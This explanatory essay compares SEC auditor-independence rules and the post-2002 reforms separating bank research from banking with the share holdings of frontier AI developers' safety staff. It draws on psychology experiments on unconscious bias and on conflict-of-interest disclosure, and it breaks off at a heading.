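# Auditor independence and analyst pay rules as models for AI safety staff

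## Auditors, research analysts and AI safety staff: who reviews whom, and who pays them

Auditor independence rules and analyst pay rules limit how a reviewer may profit from the company under review. An auditor checks a company's accounts and may not own the company's shares. A research analyst at an investment bank advises investors on which shares to buy, and the bank may not tie the analyst's pay to the deals its bankers win. US regulators wrote most of the present rules between 2000 and 2003, during a period of large accounting and banking scandals. Some writers on AI safety now propose similar rules for the people who judge whether a new AI model is safe to release, because many of them own shares in the company that wants to release it.

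### What an audit is

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which set out what it earned, owns and owes. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines those statements. The auditors write to banks to confirm balances, count a sample of the goods in the warehouse, trace invoices to payments, and question the managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, but they do not recheck every transaction. The firm then signs an opinion on whether the statements are fair in all material respects, which means free of errors big enough to change an investor's decision. If the auditors find a serious problem and the managers will not fix it, the firm can refuse to sign a clean opinion.

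US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have their accounts audited every year and to file the result with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The readers are mostly outsiders, such as shareholders, lenders and pension funds. When the SEC (2000) revised its auditor independence rules, it cited an industry estimate that about 48 percent of US households owned shares in 1999, directly or through funds, up from 19 percent in 1983. Few of these shareholders could check a company's accounts themselves. The SEC wrote that investors who doubt the auditor's independence "will derive little confidence from the auditor's opinion" and will be less likely to invest.

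However, the company pays the audit firm to look for faults in its accounts, and it can hire a different firm the next year.

The SEC understood independence as an unbiased state of mind. Because nobody can observe a state of mind directly, an auditor also fails the SEC's rule if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. Accountants call the two tests independence in fact and independence in appearance. An auditor can fail the appearance test without anyone proving that any judgement was biased.

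### What a research analyst does

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage or an investment bank and follows a group of companies, usually in one industry. The analyst forecasts their profits, sets a target price for their shares and publishes a recommendation such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". Fund managers and private investors read the analyst's reports and traditionally paid for them through the commissions on their trades.

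The same bank may also have an investment banking arm, which earns fees from the companies themselves for advising on mergers and underwriting share sales. To underwrite a sale, the bank buys new shares from the company and sells them to investors. The analyst's report can affect whether the bank wins this work, because a company's executives choose the bank and would rather not hire one whose analyst tells the public to sell the company's shares. A favourable report also helps the bank find buyers for the shares it has underwritten.

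Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November, pricing 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the underwriters, so any analyst at either bank who covers Anthropic is an affiliated analyst, one whose employer also does banking business with the company.

### The scandals, and the rules of 2000 to 2003

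The SEC's first round of rules came before the scandals. By 2000 the large accounting firms were earning fast-growing sums from consulting for the companies they audited, and the SEC proposed to restrict that work. It received almost 3,000 comment letters and heard nearly 100 witnesses over four days. Some large pension funds wanted a complete ban on consulting for audit clients. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world, and others complained that the SEC's four general principles of independence were too broad, and the SEC moved the principles from the rule to an introductory note. The final rule restricted certain services and made companies disclose what they paid for the rest.

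A year later, in December 2001, Andersen's client Enron, a Houston energy trader, filed for bankruptcy. Enron had used partnerships run by its own finance chief to keep debts off its books and report profits it had not made, and Andersen had approved the accounts. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work. As Enron was failing, Andersen employees shredded documents about it, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had long since stopped auditing public companies. Nobody proved that the consulting fees had made Andersen's auditors lenient, but the fees looked very bad. Within weeks of WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitting to billions of dollars in false profits, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Act barred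 auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients and created a new regulator for audit firms. The SEC issued detailed rules in January 2003.

The evidence against the analysts was more direct because it came from their own e-mails. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, published internal e-mails from the bank Merrill Lynch in which its star internet analyst, Henry Blodget, and his team dismissed some shares as junk while publishing favourable ratings on them. Merrill paid $100 million to settle the next month. At Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, the telecoms analyst Jack Grubman had raised his rating on AT&T in 1999, a few months before Salomon helped lead a share sale of about $10 billion for AT&T's wireless business. Grubman later boasted in an e-mail that the upgrade was part of a bargain involving nursery school places for his children.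 When the e-mail surfaced, he said he had made the bargain up. In the Global Settlement of April 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from banking.

### Who checks an AI model

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a developer releases a model, its own employees and outsiders share the job of finding out whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or deceive the people supervising it, and whether the safeguards against these dangers work.

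Internal safety staff run the tests, write up the risks and advise on release. They can study a model long before the public sees it and question the people who trained it, but they usually do not make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviewed the test results and made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and a committee of the board could reverse the decision. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was unusual in giving a safety reviewer formal power over a release. The chief executive made the decision together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

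Anthropic has already borrowed something from auditor independence in choosing the board that oversees its executives. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC before selling shares, describes a trust that is meant to consist of "financially disinterested trustees" and that can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust's class of shares carries no right to profits. But employees, rather than the trustees, test the models, and job advertisements for safety roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer equity alongside salary.

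Outside evaluators do some of the same testing as the developer's staff. They include non-profits such as METR, commercial firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and their funding comes from donors, clients or taxpayers. An auditor can withhold a clean opinion that the law requires a company to obtain. An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually does not have to wait for its approval.

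An outside evaluator may not control its own report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers give evaluators more access, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Readers often cannot tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know these contracts firsthand but also stand to gain from a larger market for audits.

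Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the evaluator could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

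### How AI companies pay in shares

Frontier developers pay many of their staff partly in equity, usually share options or stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. A stock unit is a promise of a share. Employees normally have to earn either one by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Under a common schedule, someone granted 4,800 units earns none during the first year, 1,200 at the end of it, and then 100 a month until the fourth anniversary. If she resigns or is dismissed after eighteen months, she keeps 1,800 units and loses the other 3,000.

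Even vested shares are hard to sell if the company is private, because they don't trade on an exchange. Private companies therefore occasionally hold tender offers, which give staff a few weeks to sell some of their shares at a set price to the company or to buyers it has approved. Once a company lists on an exchange, staff can sell to anyone, but usually only after a lock-up, a period during which insiders have agreed not to sell.

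Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, each option was worth about $80, so the options were worth roughly $144 billion and the other awards $91 billion. The sum, $235 billion, is close to the $232 billion total in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026).

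Spread over some 5,300 employees, the sum is about $44 million each, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, also put the average above $40 million. The typical employee has much less, because early employees hold so much of the total and some of it probably belongs to people who have left. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early ones held more than $100 million (Fore counted at least 400 in the second group). The median employee therefore probably had something like $10 million. That is still several times the company's average yearly staff cost per worker, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put at about $1.3 million, or $107,000 a month.

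None of these figures separates safety staff from engineers or salespeople, but more specific information is available for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan took over that post from Sam McCandlish in 2024. Both are among the seven founders, and Cameron estimates each founder's fortune at more than $20 billion. Fore reports that the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

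Most of the staff's wealth still moves with the share price. The filing let directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders sell some shares from the first day of trading, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) notes a cap of 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings. Further releases, which cover other shareholders too, follow the timetable in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026):

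| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million (staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders) |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More follow over the rest of the year. Meanwhile the price moves quickly. It closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, so an employee with $10 million in shares on Thursday evening had lost about $900,000 by Friday evening.

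OpenAI is still private. It took its first formal step towards a listing in June, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, but Anthropic listed first, as Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. OpenAI's staff have had to rely on tender offers to sell their shares. In August 2026, current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to 李, in *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO"). Together with earlier offers of about $1.5 billion and $6.6 billion, staff have taken out more than $15 billion. OpenAI does not publish how much they still hold, or how much of that belongs to people who work on safety.

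Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, so its staff receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet trades on Nasdaq, and staff can sell their shares once they vest, except during periods when company rules forbid trading. Alphabet reported about $22.8 billion of stock-based pay for the whole group in 2024 and gives no separate figure for DeepMind. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a delayed AI model would probably affect its share price much less than the same delay would affect Anthropic's.

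### Whose employee the reviewer is

An auditor works for an accounting firm and judges another company. That company's fees help pay her salary, but it cannot promote or dismiss her. A rule against owning its shares restricts her little, since she can invest in almost anything else. An outside evaluator of AI models is in much the same position. A bank's research analyst also judges a company that is not her employer, and the pressure on her comes from colleagues who want that company's business.

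A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI is an employee of the company she judges. It pays her salary, decides on her promotion and can dismiss her, and this would still be true if it stopped giving her shares.

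## How a financial stake can change a reviewer's judgement

Suppose a safety researcher holds $10 million in her employer's shares. She is testing a model a week before its release, and some of the results look bad. She might conclude that the model is dangerous but understate the danger in her report, because a delay would cost her money. Or she might hope that the results mean nothing, find a plausible technical reason to dismiss them, and sincerely report that the model is safe.

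E-mails from Merrill Lynch's internet analysts showed that they slanted their reports deliberately. Unconscious bias leaves no such e-mails, and the reviewer herself would deny it. Rules that fine reviewers for misleading people can deter deliberate slanting, but they do little to prevent unconscious bias, because the biased reviewer thinks she is right.

### A threshold for raising the alarm

A simple model shows how money affects a reviewer who knows what she is doing. Let p be the probability that the AI system has a dangerous flaw, H the harm that a delay would prevent if the flaw is real, and C the loss that the delay would cause everyone affected. Assume the company acts on her warning. A reviewer with no stake gives a warning when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H.

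Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer suspects a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm, and that raising the alarm would cause a delay costing $100 million. She should speak up whenever she thinks the flaw is more than 1 percent likely. If she also owns $10 million in shares and an alarm would lower their price by 5 percent, speaking up would cost her $500,000. If she cared about her own dollars exactly as much as other people's, this loss would raise her threshold only from 1 percent to 1.005 percent.

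Few people weigh their own losses and other people's equally, so the model needs a weight, w, for how many dollars of other people's losses bother the reviewer as much as one dollar of her own. If S is her stake and d is the expected fall in the price, the threshold becomes (C + w × S × d) / H.

| Weight on her own money (w) | Threshold with $100,000 in shares | Threshold with $10 million in shares |
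|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00005% | 1.005% |
| 100 | 1.005% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.05% | 6% |

A weight of 1,000 is less extreme than it sounds, since anyone who would not give up $1 to prevent $900 of damage spread among strangers has a weight of more than 900. A researcher with a weight of about 1,000 who thought the flaw was 3 percent likely would keep quiet if she held $10 million in shares, but would still report it if she held $100,000.

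The shares also give her a reason to speak up, because they would lose value if the flaw caused a disaster. Suppose a disaster would halve the price. She then risks $5 million by staying silent, and at a weight of 1,000 her threshold falls from 6 percent to 4 percent. If she cared only about her shares, she would compare a certain 5 percent loss with a possible 50 percent loss and raise the alarm once the flaw was 10 percent likely, however many shares she owned. But this incentive only covers harm that the company pays for. If outsiders bore most of the damage and the price fell by just 10 percent, silence would be better for the value of her shares until the flaw was 50 percent likely.

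Unconscious bias instead changes her estimate, p. Her threshold can stay at 1 percent while she estimates 0.8 percent from results that would lead a disinterested colleague to estimate 3 percent.

### Experiments on bias that people do not notice

Psychologists have argued for decades that auditors' bias is mostly unconscious. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, called impartial audits impossible under the arrangements of the time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, coined the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals fail to notice how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them.

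*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the most relevant experiments. The researchers gave each of 139 practising auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million. The company had recorded the whole $212 million difference between the price and the team's net assets as goodwill, an asset that it would not have to write down every year. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them to check the company's books.

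Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). With five cases each, that comes to about two extra approvals for every five auditors. When the auditors worked out the right figures themselves, those working for the company also came to more favourable numbers, but the paper reports this difference as not significant, at p = 0.081. (The test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.046, so one of the two must be a mistake.)

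The effect is modest, but the auditors had little reason to be biased. The client was imaginary, and nobody paid them more for approving its accounts. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, after its conviction, and had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". But the experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too harsh.

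To find out whether money or loyalty caused the bias, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers. Groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, negotiated the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value that the clients never saw. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. Even so, the average estimate was $17.6 million among the sellers' agents and $9.8 million among the buyers' agents.

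The agents knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers paid some agents a flat $9, some according to the price their client got, and some whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. The payment method did not significantly affect the private estimates. Agents on the flat fee still leaned towards their clients, though they gained nothing by doing so. In another experiment with 112 new people, every agent got the flat fee, and the gap between the two sides was $5.2 million. The gap did not depend significantly on whether the agents had met their clients or chatted with them first.

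If this carries over to AI companies, taking away a safety researcher's shares would leave much of her bias in place, because she would still be on the company's side. But the experiment doesn't show that money has no effect. It had only 56 agents, spread over six groups, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the sums were tiny.

The agents had also already given their clients an opinion, and some may have stuck to it in private to be consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but expect this wish for consistency to affect working professionals even more strongly. A safety researcher who had already told a meeting that a model looked fine would be in a similar position.

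### Whether it helps to disclose the stake

Regulators often let a reviewer keep a conflict of interest as long as readers know about it. They hope that readers will discount the advice, and that the reviewer, knowing this, will behave better. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure could make the advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes an experiment in which 147 students valued jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For some of this second group, a notice under the advice told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The jars held $18.16 on average,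 according to Cain's dissertation of the same title.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

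The advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly, so most of the exaggeration was deliberate. With disclosure, they suggested about $7 more than they believed, roughly twice the exaggeration without it. The estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but the extra discount was less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4.

In the coin-jar experiment, students tended to underestimate how much money was in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, later published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 when the estimator did not know this, and $255,000 when they had to write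 out a disclosure by hand.

Some advisers may have exaggerated more after giving a warning because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. Others may have felt that, once they had warned people, misleading them was acceptable. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up studies that support the second explanation more clearly. Participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came before it. When the researchers looked for strategic exaggeration, they found that some advisers inflated their advice but a smaller group toned it down.

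Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two prize draws and stood to gain if people chose the worse one. Among people who received the bad recommendation, 52 percent followed it when they did not know about the conflict and 81 percent when the adviser had disclosed it. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that turning it down would be like accusing the adviser. A manager who doubts a colleague's safety report might feel the same awkwardness, especially if both own the same shares.

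Later results are mixed. A direct repeat of the house-price experiment again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, although it had little or no effect on recipients' guesses. When its results were combined with the original study's, recipients earned less with disclosure. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of the norms they work under. This can reduce bias where advisers see their job as putting clients first, but increase it where they expect everyone to look after themselves.

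In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the encouraging results from disclosure experiments carry over to professions such as medicine. In their view, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor's bias is often unintentional. An AI safety report is probably more like the doctor's advice. If its author discloses $10 million in shares, the reader still can't tell whether to treat a 1 percent estimate of danger as 1 percent, 2 percent or 10 percent.

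### Reputation, liability and professional identity

Many economists think reviewers have stronger incentives to stay honest than this research suggests. They argue that an audit firm relies on its reputation to serve thousands of clients, so it should not risk that reputation for one of them. Enron's fees were well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended on that client much more than the firm did, and the firm's interest in its reputation did not prevent its collapse.

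Reputation did restrain advisers in an experiment by Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. Their 72 participants also worked with jars of coins, but here clients gave their advisers star ratings, and later clients could use the ratings to choose an adviser. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client picked her and another 50 cents if the client then chose a particular jar. The advisers showed a systematic bias towards that jar only when the experimenters told clients about the extra 50 cents.

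So the threat of losing customers worked, at least until disclosure weakened it. But conditions were favourable, because attracting a client paid more than steering one, and clients learned within minutes what their chosen jar was worth. If a safety researcher wrongly clears a model, the flaw may take years to surface, or may never surface.

In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) tested whether disclosure and the threat of a fine reduce bias in advice. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers. The advisers could tell that the best estimate of an asset's value was 38, on a scale from 1 to 100, but earned more if the investor guessed high. Without disclosure, their advice was off by 20 points on average, whether or not the investor could punish them. With disclosure alone, it was off by 15, which was not a significant improvement. When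 investors knew about the conflict and could also pay to have the adviser fined for bad advice, the error fell to 10. Only 15 percent of those investors used the fine, so most of the improvement came from the threat of it.

Once an investor in this experiment asked for a fine, bad advice was certain to be punished. Church and Kuang acknowledge that real punishment is less reliable, because bad luck can also make honest advice turn out wrong. The threshold model shows roughly how much this matters. The researcher with $10 million in shares loses $500,000 for certain if she raises the alarm. A 1 percent chance of disaster would match that loss only if the disaster cost her $50 million personally. The fall in her shares would cost her $5 million, so fines and a ruined career would have to be as bad for her as losing another $45 million. If she had only a one-in-ten chance of getting caught,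 they would have to be as bad as losing $450 million. Penalties that large would return her to the 1 percent threshold of someone with no shares, provided that her bias was deliberate.

Professional identity might also reduce unconscious bias. King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, set out to challenge the claim that auditors cannot be independent. In his game, 44 students played managers who could steal from investors, and 44 played auditors who had to guess how much their manager was stealing. Suspicious auditors ran more thorough and more expensive audits. When managers could send reassuring but non-binding messages and build up a record of good behaviour in early rounds, auditors trusted them more and managers stole more.

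King then let some of the auditors get to know one another during the instructions. He also told them that he would reveal to the group which of them had incurred the highest damages for missed fraud. The extra trust disappeared, although the financial incentives had not changed. This result is only suggestive, because there were just eleven pairs in each version of the game. The effect of group pressure depends on what the group values. King's auditors would have been embarrassed to miss a fraud, but a safety team whose members all own shares in the company might be more embarrassed by a false alarm.

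The two camps debated the 2002 reforms. Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, objected that the psychologists had paid too little attention to how the new rules changed incentives for companies as well as their auditors, and he wanted more research before further reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk and that the auditing industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its profits.

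### From ten dollars to ten million

Laboratory experiments are a good way to establish cause. Moore and colleagues assigned auditors to a client at random, so the higher approval rate cannot be due to lenient people seeking out generous clients. The experiments also show that bias can occur without bad character or much money at stake, which is evidence that hiring conscientious people is not enough.

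The experiments are a much weaker guide to the size of the effect in an AI company. The agents in the valuation experiment were playing for about $10, and a researcher with $10 million in shares has a million times as much at stake. Nobody can simply scale up the bias to match, because a larger sum is more tempting but may also make her suspicious of her own motives, which $10 would not. Someone who already has $10 million may also care less about the next $500,000 than someone with a mortgage and no savings.

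The experiments also lasted only an hour or two, so small, defensible judgements could not add up to a large error over several years. Participants had no promotion to lose and no colleagues whose house purchases depended on the share price. Nor did they face lawyers, journalists or a professional regulator. Studies of working stock analysts and of environmental auditors in India come closer to these conditions, though they do not involve fortunes of this size.

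## The ban on auditors owning shares in their clients

An auditor who works on a US public company's accounts may not own even one of its shares, and neither may the auditor's spouse. The ban is part of Rule 2-01, the SEC's rule on auditor independence, which also limits auditors' fees, consulting work and job moves.

### From the general standard to the ban

The rule's general standard requires an auditor to be independent in fact and in appearance. To apply it, the SEC first considers whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest, has her check her own work, makes her in effect the client's manager or employee, or makes her the client's advocate. An AI company's safety staff are its employees, so they would fail this standard even if they owned no shares.

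Some commenters on the rule in 2000 wanted the SEC to drop the appearance test because they found its "reasonable investor" standard too vague. The SEC answered that a test of what goes on in an auditor's mind would be even vaguer. To reduce the uncertainty, it listed relationships that automatically disqualify an auditor. It chose those in which it thought bias, or a public belief in bias, was likely enough to justify disqualification.

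Financial interests come first on the list of prohibited arrangements. An auditor who holds a client's shares breaks the rule even if nobody shows that the shares affected her work. An arrangement not on the list can still fail the general standard.

### Which investments count

An auditor may not have a direct financial interest in a client, or a material indirect one, during the period the accounts cover or while her firm is engaged to audit them. Direct interests include shares, bonds and options of any amount. The ban also covers the accounting firm and its pension fund.

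An auditor's financial interest in a client is indirect when she holds it through something else, such as a fund that owns the client's shares. To stop auditors from using funds to get round the ban, the rules treat her interest as direct if she controls the fund or helps to choose its investments. They also treat it as direct if the fund is not a diversified investment company and has at least 20 percent of its money in the client.

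*Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) describes a partner whose wife, without his knowledge, had a $250 interest in a company whose audit he led. She held it through a neighbourhood investment club. Members of such a club normally choose its shares together, so her interest would be direct and $250 would be enough to break the rule.

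Other indirect interests break the rule only if they are material. When PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) investigated its staff's holdings in 1999, auditors generally set the threshold for materiality at 5 percent of a person's net worth, according to Fardella and colleagues. Suppose a partner worth $1 million puts $10,000 into a private investment partnership and has no say in its decisions. If the partnership has 25 percent of its money in the client, he has a direct interest of $2,500, which the rule forbids. If it has 15 percent there, he has an indirect interest of $1,500, far below the $50,000 threshold.

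An auditor may own up to 5 percent of a diversified mutual fund without checking what the fund holds, as long as neither the fund nor another company in its group is an audit client. The SEC allowed this so that auditors could save without constantly monitoring their funds' investments.

The SEC treats an auditor who makes investment decisions for a trust or an estate as if she owned the shares it holds, because she has a duty to preserve their value. It also restricts borrowing from clients, with exceptions for car loans secured on the car and for mortgages she took out before the ban applied. An auditor may not keep more money in a client bank than deposit insurance covers, because she might then have to decide whether to warn the public that the bank could fail while some of her own savings there were uninsured.

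Anyone who inherits a client's shares or receives them as a gift must sell them within 30 days of both knowing about them and being free to sell. A firm taking on a new client must make sure its people have sold their shares in that client before it signs the engagement letter or starts work, whichever comes first.

### Who is a covered person

The ban on direct investments applies to covered persons, their spouses or live-in partners, and their dependants. The SEC defines four groups of covered persons:

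- The audit team, including colleagues whom it consults on technical or industry questions.
- The chain of command: everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive, as well as those who evaluate the lead partner, recommend her pay or oversee the quality of the audit.
- Other partners and managers who have provided at least ten hours of non-audit services to the client in the year, or who expect to do so regularly.
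- All other partners in the office where the lead partner mainly works on the audit.

An "office" can be a group of colleagues who serve the same clients from several cities, and one large building can contain several offices. Partners and staff outside these four groups may own shares in the firm's audit clients, but none may hold more than 5 percent of a client or control it.

Suppose a firm's Chicago office audits a listed manufacturer. Ana, the engagement partner, leads the audit. Ben is a tax partner in the same office and does no work for the manufacturer. Chloe is a junior auditor in Denver who works only for other clients.

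| Holding | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 of the manufacturer's shares | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Spouse has bought $1,000 of the shares | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Spouse works there, outside accounting, and receives shares as pay | Banned | Allowed if unavoidable, but the spouse must sell within 30 days of being free to | Allowed |
| Financially independent adult child owns $1,000 of the shares | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
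| $1,000 in a diversified mutual fund that owns the shares | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6 percent of the manufacturer | Banned | Banned | Banned |

If Ana's team wants to consult Chloe about the audit, Chloe must sell her shares first. Selling them afterwards would not undo the breach. Chloe could keep the shares if she stayed out of the audit, even if she worked in the same office as Ana, because the rule on the lead partner's office applies only to partners.

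If one covered person breaches the ban, the whole firm can lose its independence from the client, and the client may then have to pay for a new audit. The SEC makes an exception for some accidental breaches if the person corrects them promptly and the firm has adequate controls.

### Why the SEC narrowed the ban in 2000

Until the 2000 revision, the SEC's ban covered every partner in a firm, some of its managers, and their families, even if they had nothing to do with the audit. By the SEC's count, the five largest firms audited 12,769 of the 16,653 companies that filed audited accounts, so a partner in one of these firms could not own shares in about 2,550 companies on average, or 15 percent of the total. A partner's spouse who worked for one of those companies could not own its shares, even through a retirement plan.

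The SEC thought the old ban was broader than investors needed. Accounting firms now had offices in hundreds of cities, most of their partners could not influence a given audit, and in more couples both people had careers. The SEC did not argue that narrowing the ban would make auditors more independent. It expected the change to give 120,000 to 140,000 professional employees more freedom to invest and perhaps to help firms recruit. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting analyst, testified that restrictions on owning shares were "the real problem" in attracting talented people to auditing.

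Two former heads of large accounting firms wanted a wider ban. J. Michael Cook of Deloitte & Touche said that no partner should have a financial interest in any of the firm's audit clients. Ray Groves of Ernst & Young preferred to keep the ban on direct investments for all partners. Supporters of this view wanted partners to treat every client as a client of the whole firm, and wanted a firm to be able to call any partner into an audit at short notice without first checking what she owned. Another commenter, John Spadafora, feared that auditors would be tempted to pass inside information to colleagues who were free to invest.

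### Changes since then

Later amendments have mostly relaxed the rules on loans and on companies linked to the client. Under the 2000 rule, an audit firm was not independent if it borrowed from anyone who held more than 10 percent of the client's shares, even if the lender held them on behalf of its own customers. This caused particular trouble for investment funds, because a firm could lose its independence from one fund if its lender held more than 10 percent of another fund in the same group.

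The SEC's *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships* (2019) replaced the 10 percent limit with a test of whether the lender has significant influence over the client. The SEC argued that many trivial breaches took up auditors' and company directors' time and could make people take major breaches less seriously.

In October 2020 the SEC adopted further amendments, which took effect in June 2021. They exempt student loans that a person took out before becoming a covered person. They also slightly loosen the ban on owning shares. Previously, a covered person could not own shares in any company with the same controlling owner as the client. The ban now applies to such a company only if it and the client are both material to that owner.

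The 2020 amendments also help companies that are about to list. If a company first files with the SEC in 2026 and its financial year is the calendar year, its auditor must have met the SEC's rules since the start of 2025. For earlier years, other applicable independence standards are enough. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 amendments allow the audit team to own the client's shares.

Sibayan's *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes* (December 2025) relayed a newspaper report that the SEC was considering changes to its conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, still has its own ethics rules that it adopted temporarily more than twenty years ago. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in May 2026 that the PCAOB could revise or rescind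 them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

A month later, Hohl denied that the SEC was trying to weaken auditor independence (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). His office was updating its published answers to common questions and looking at private equity firms' investments in accounting firms. Two directors of a company had also complained to him that the independence rules left them no choice of auditor. As of June 2026, the SEC had announced no plan to let audit teams own their clients' shares.

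### The PricewaterhouseCoopers investigation

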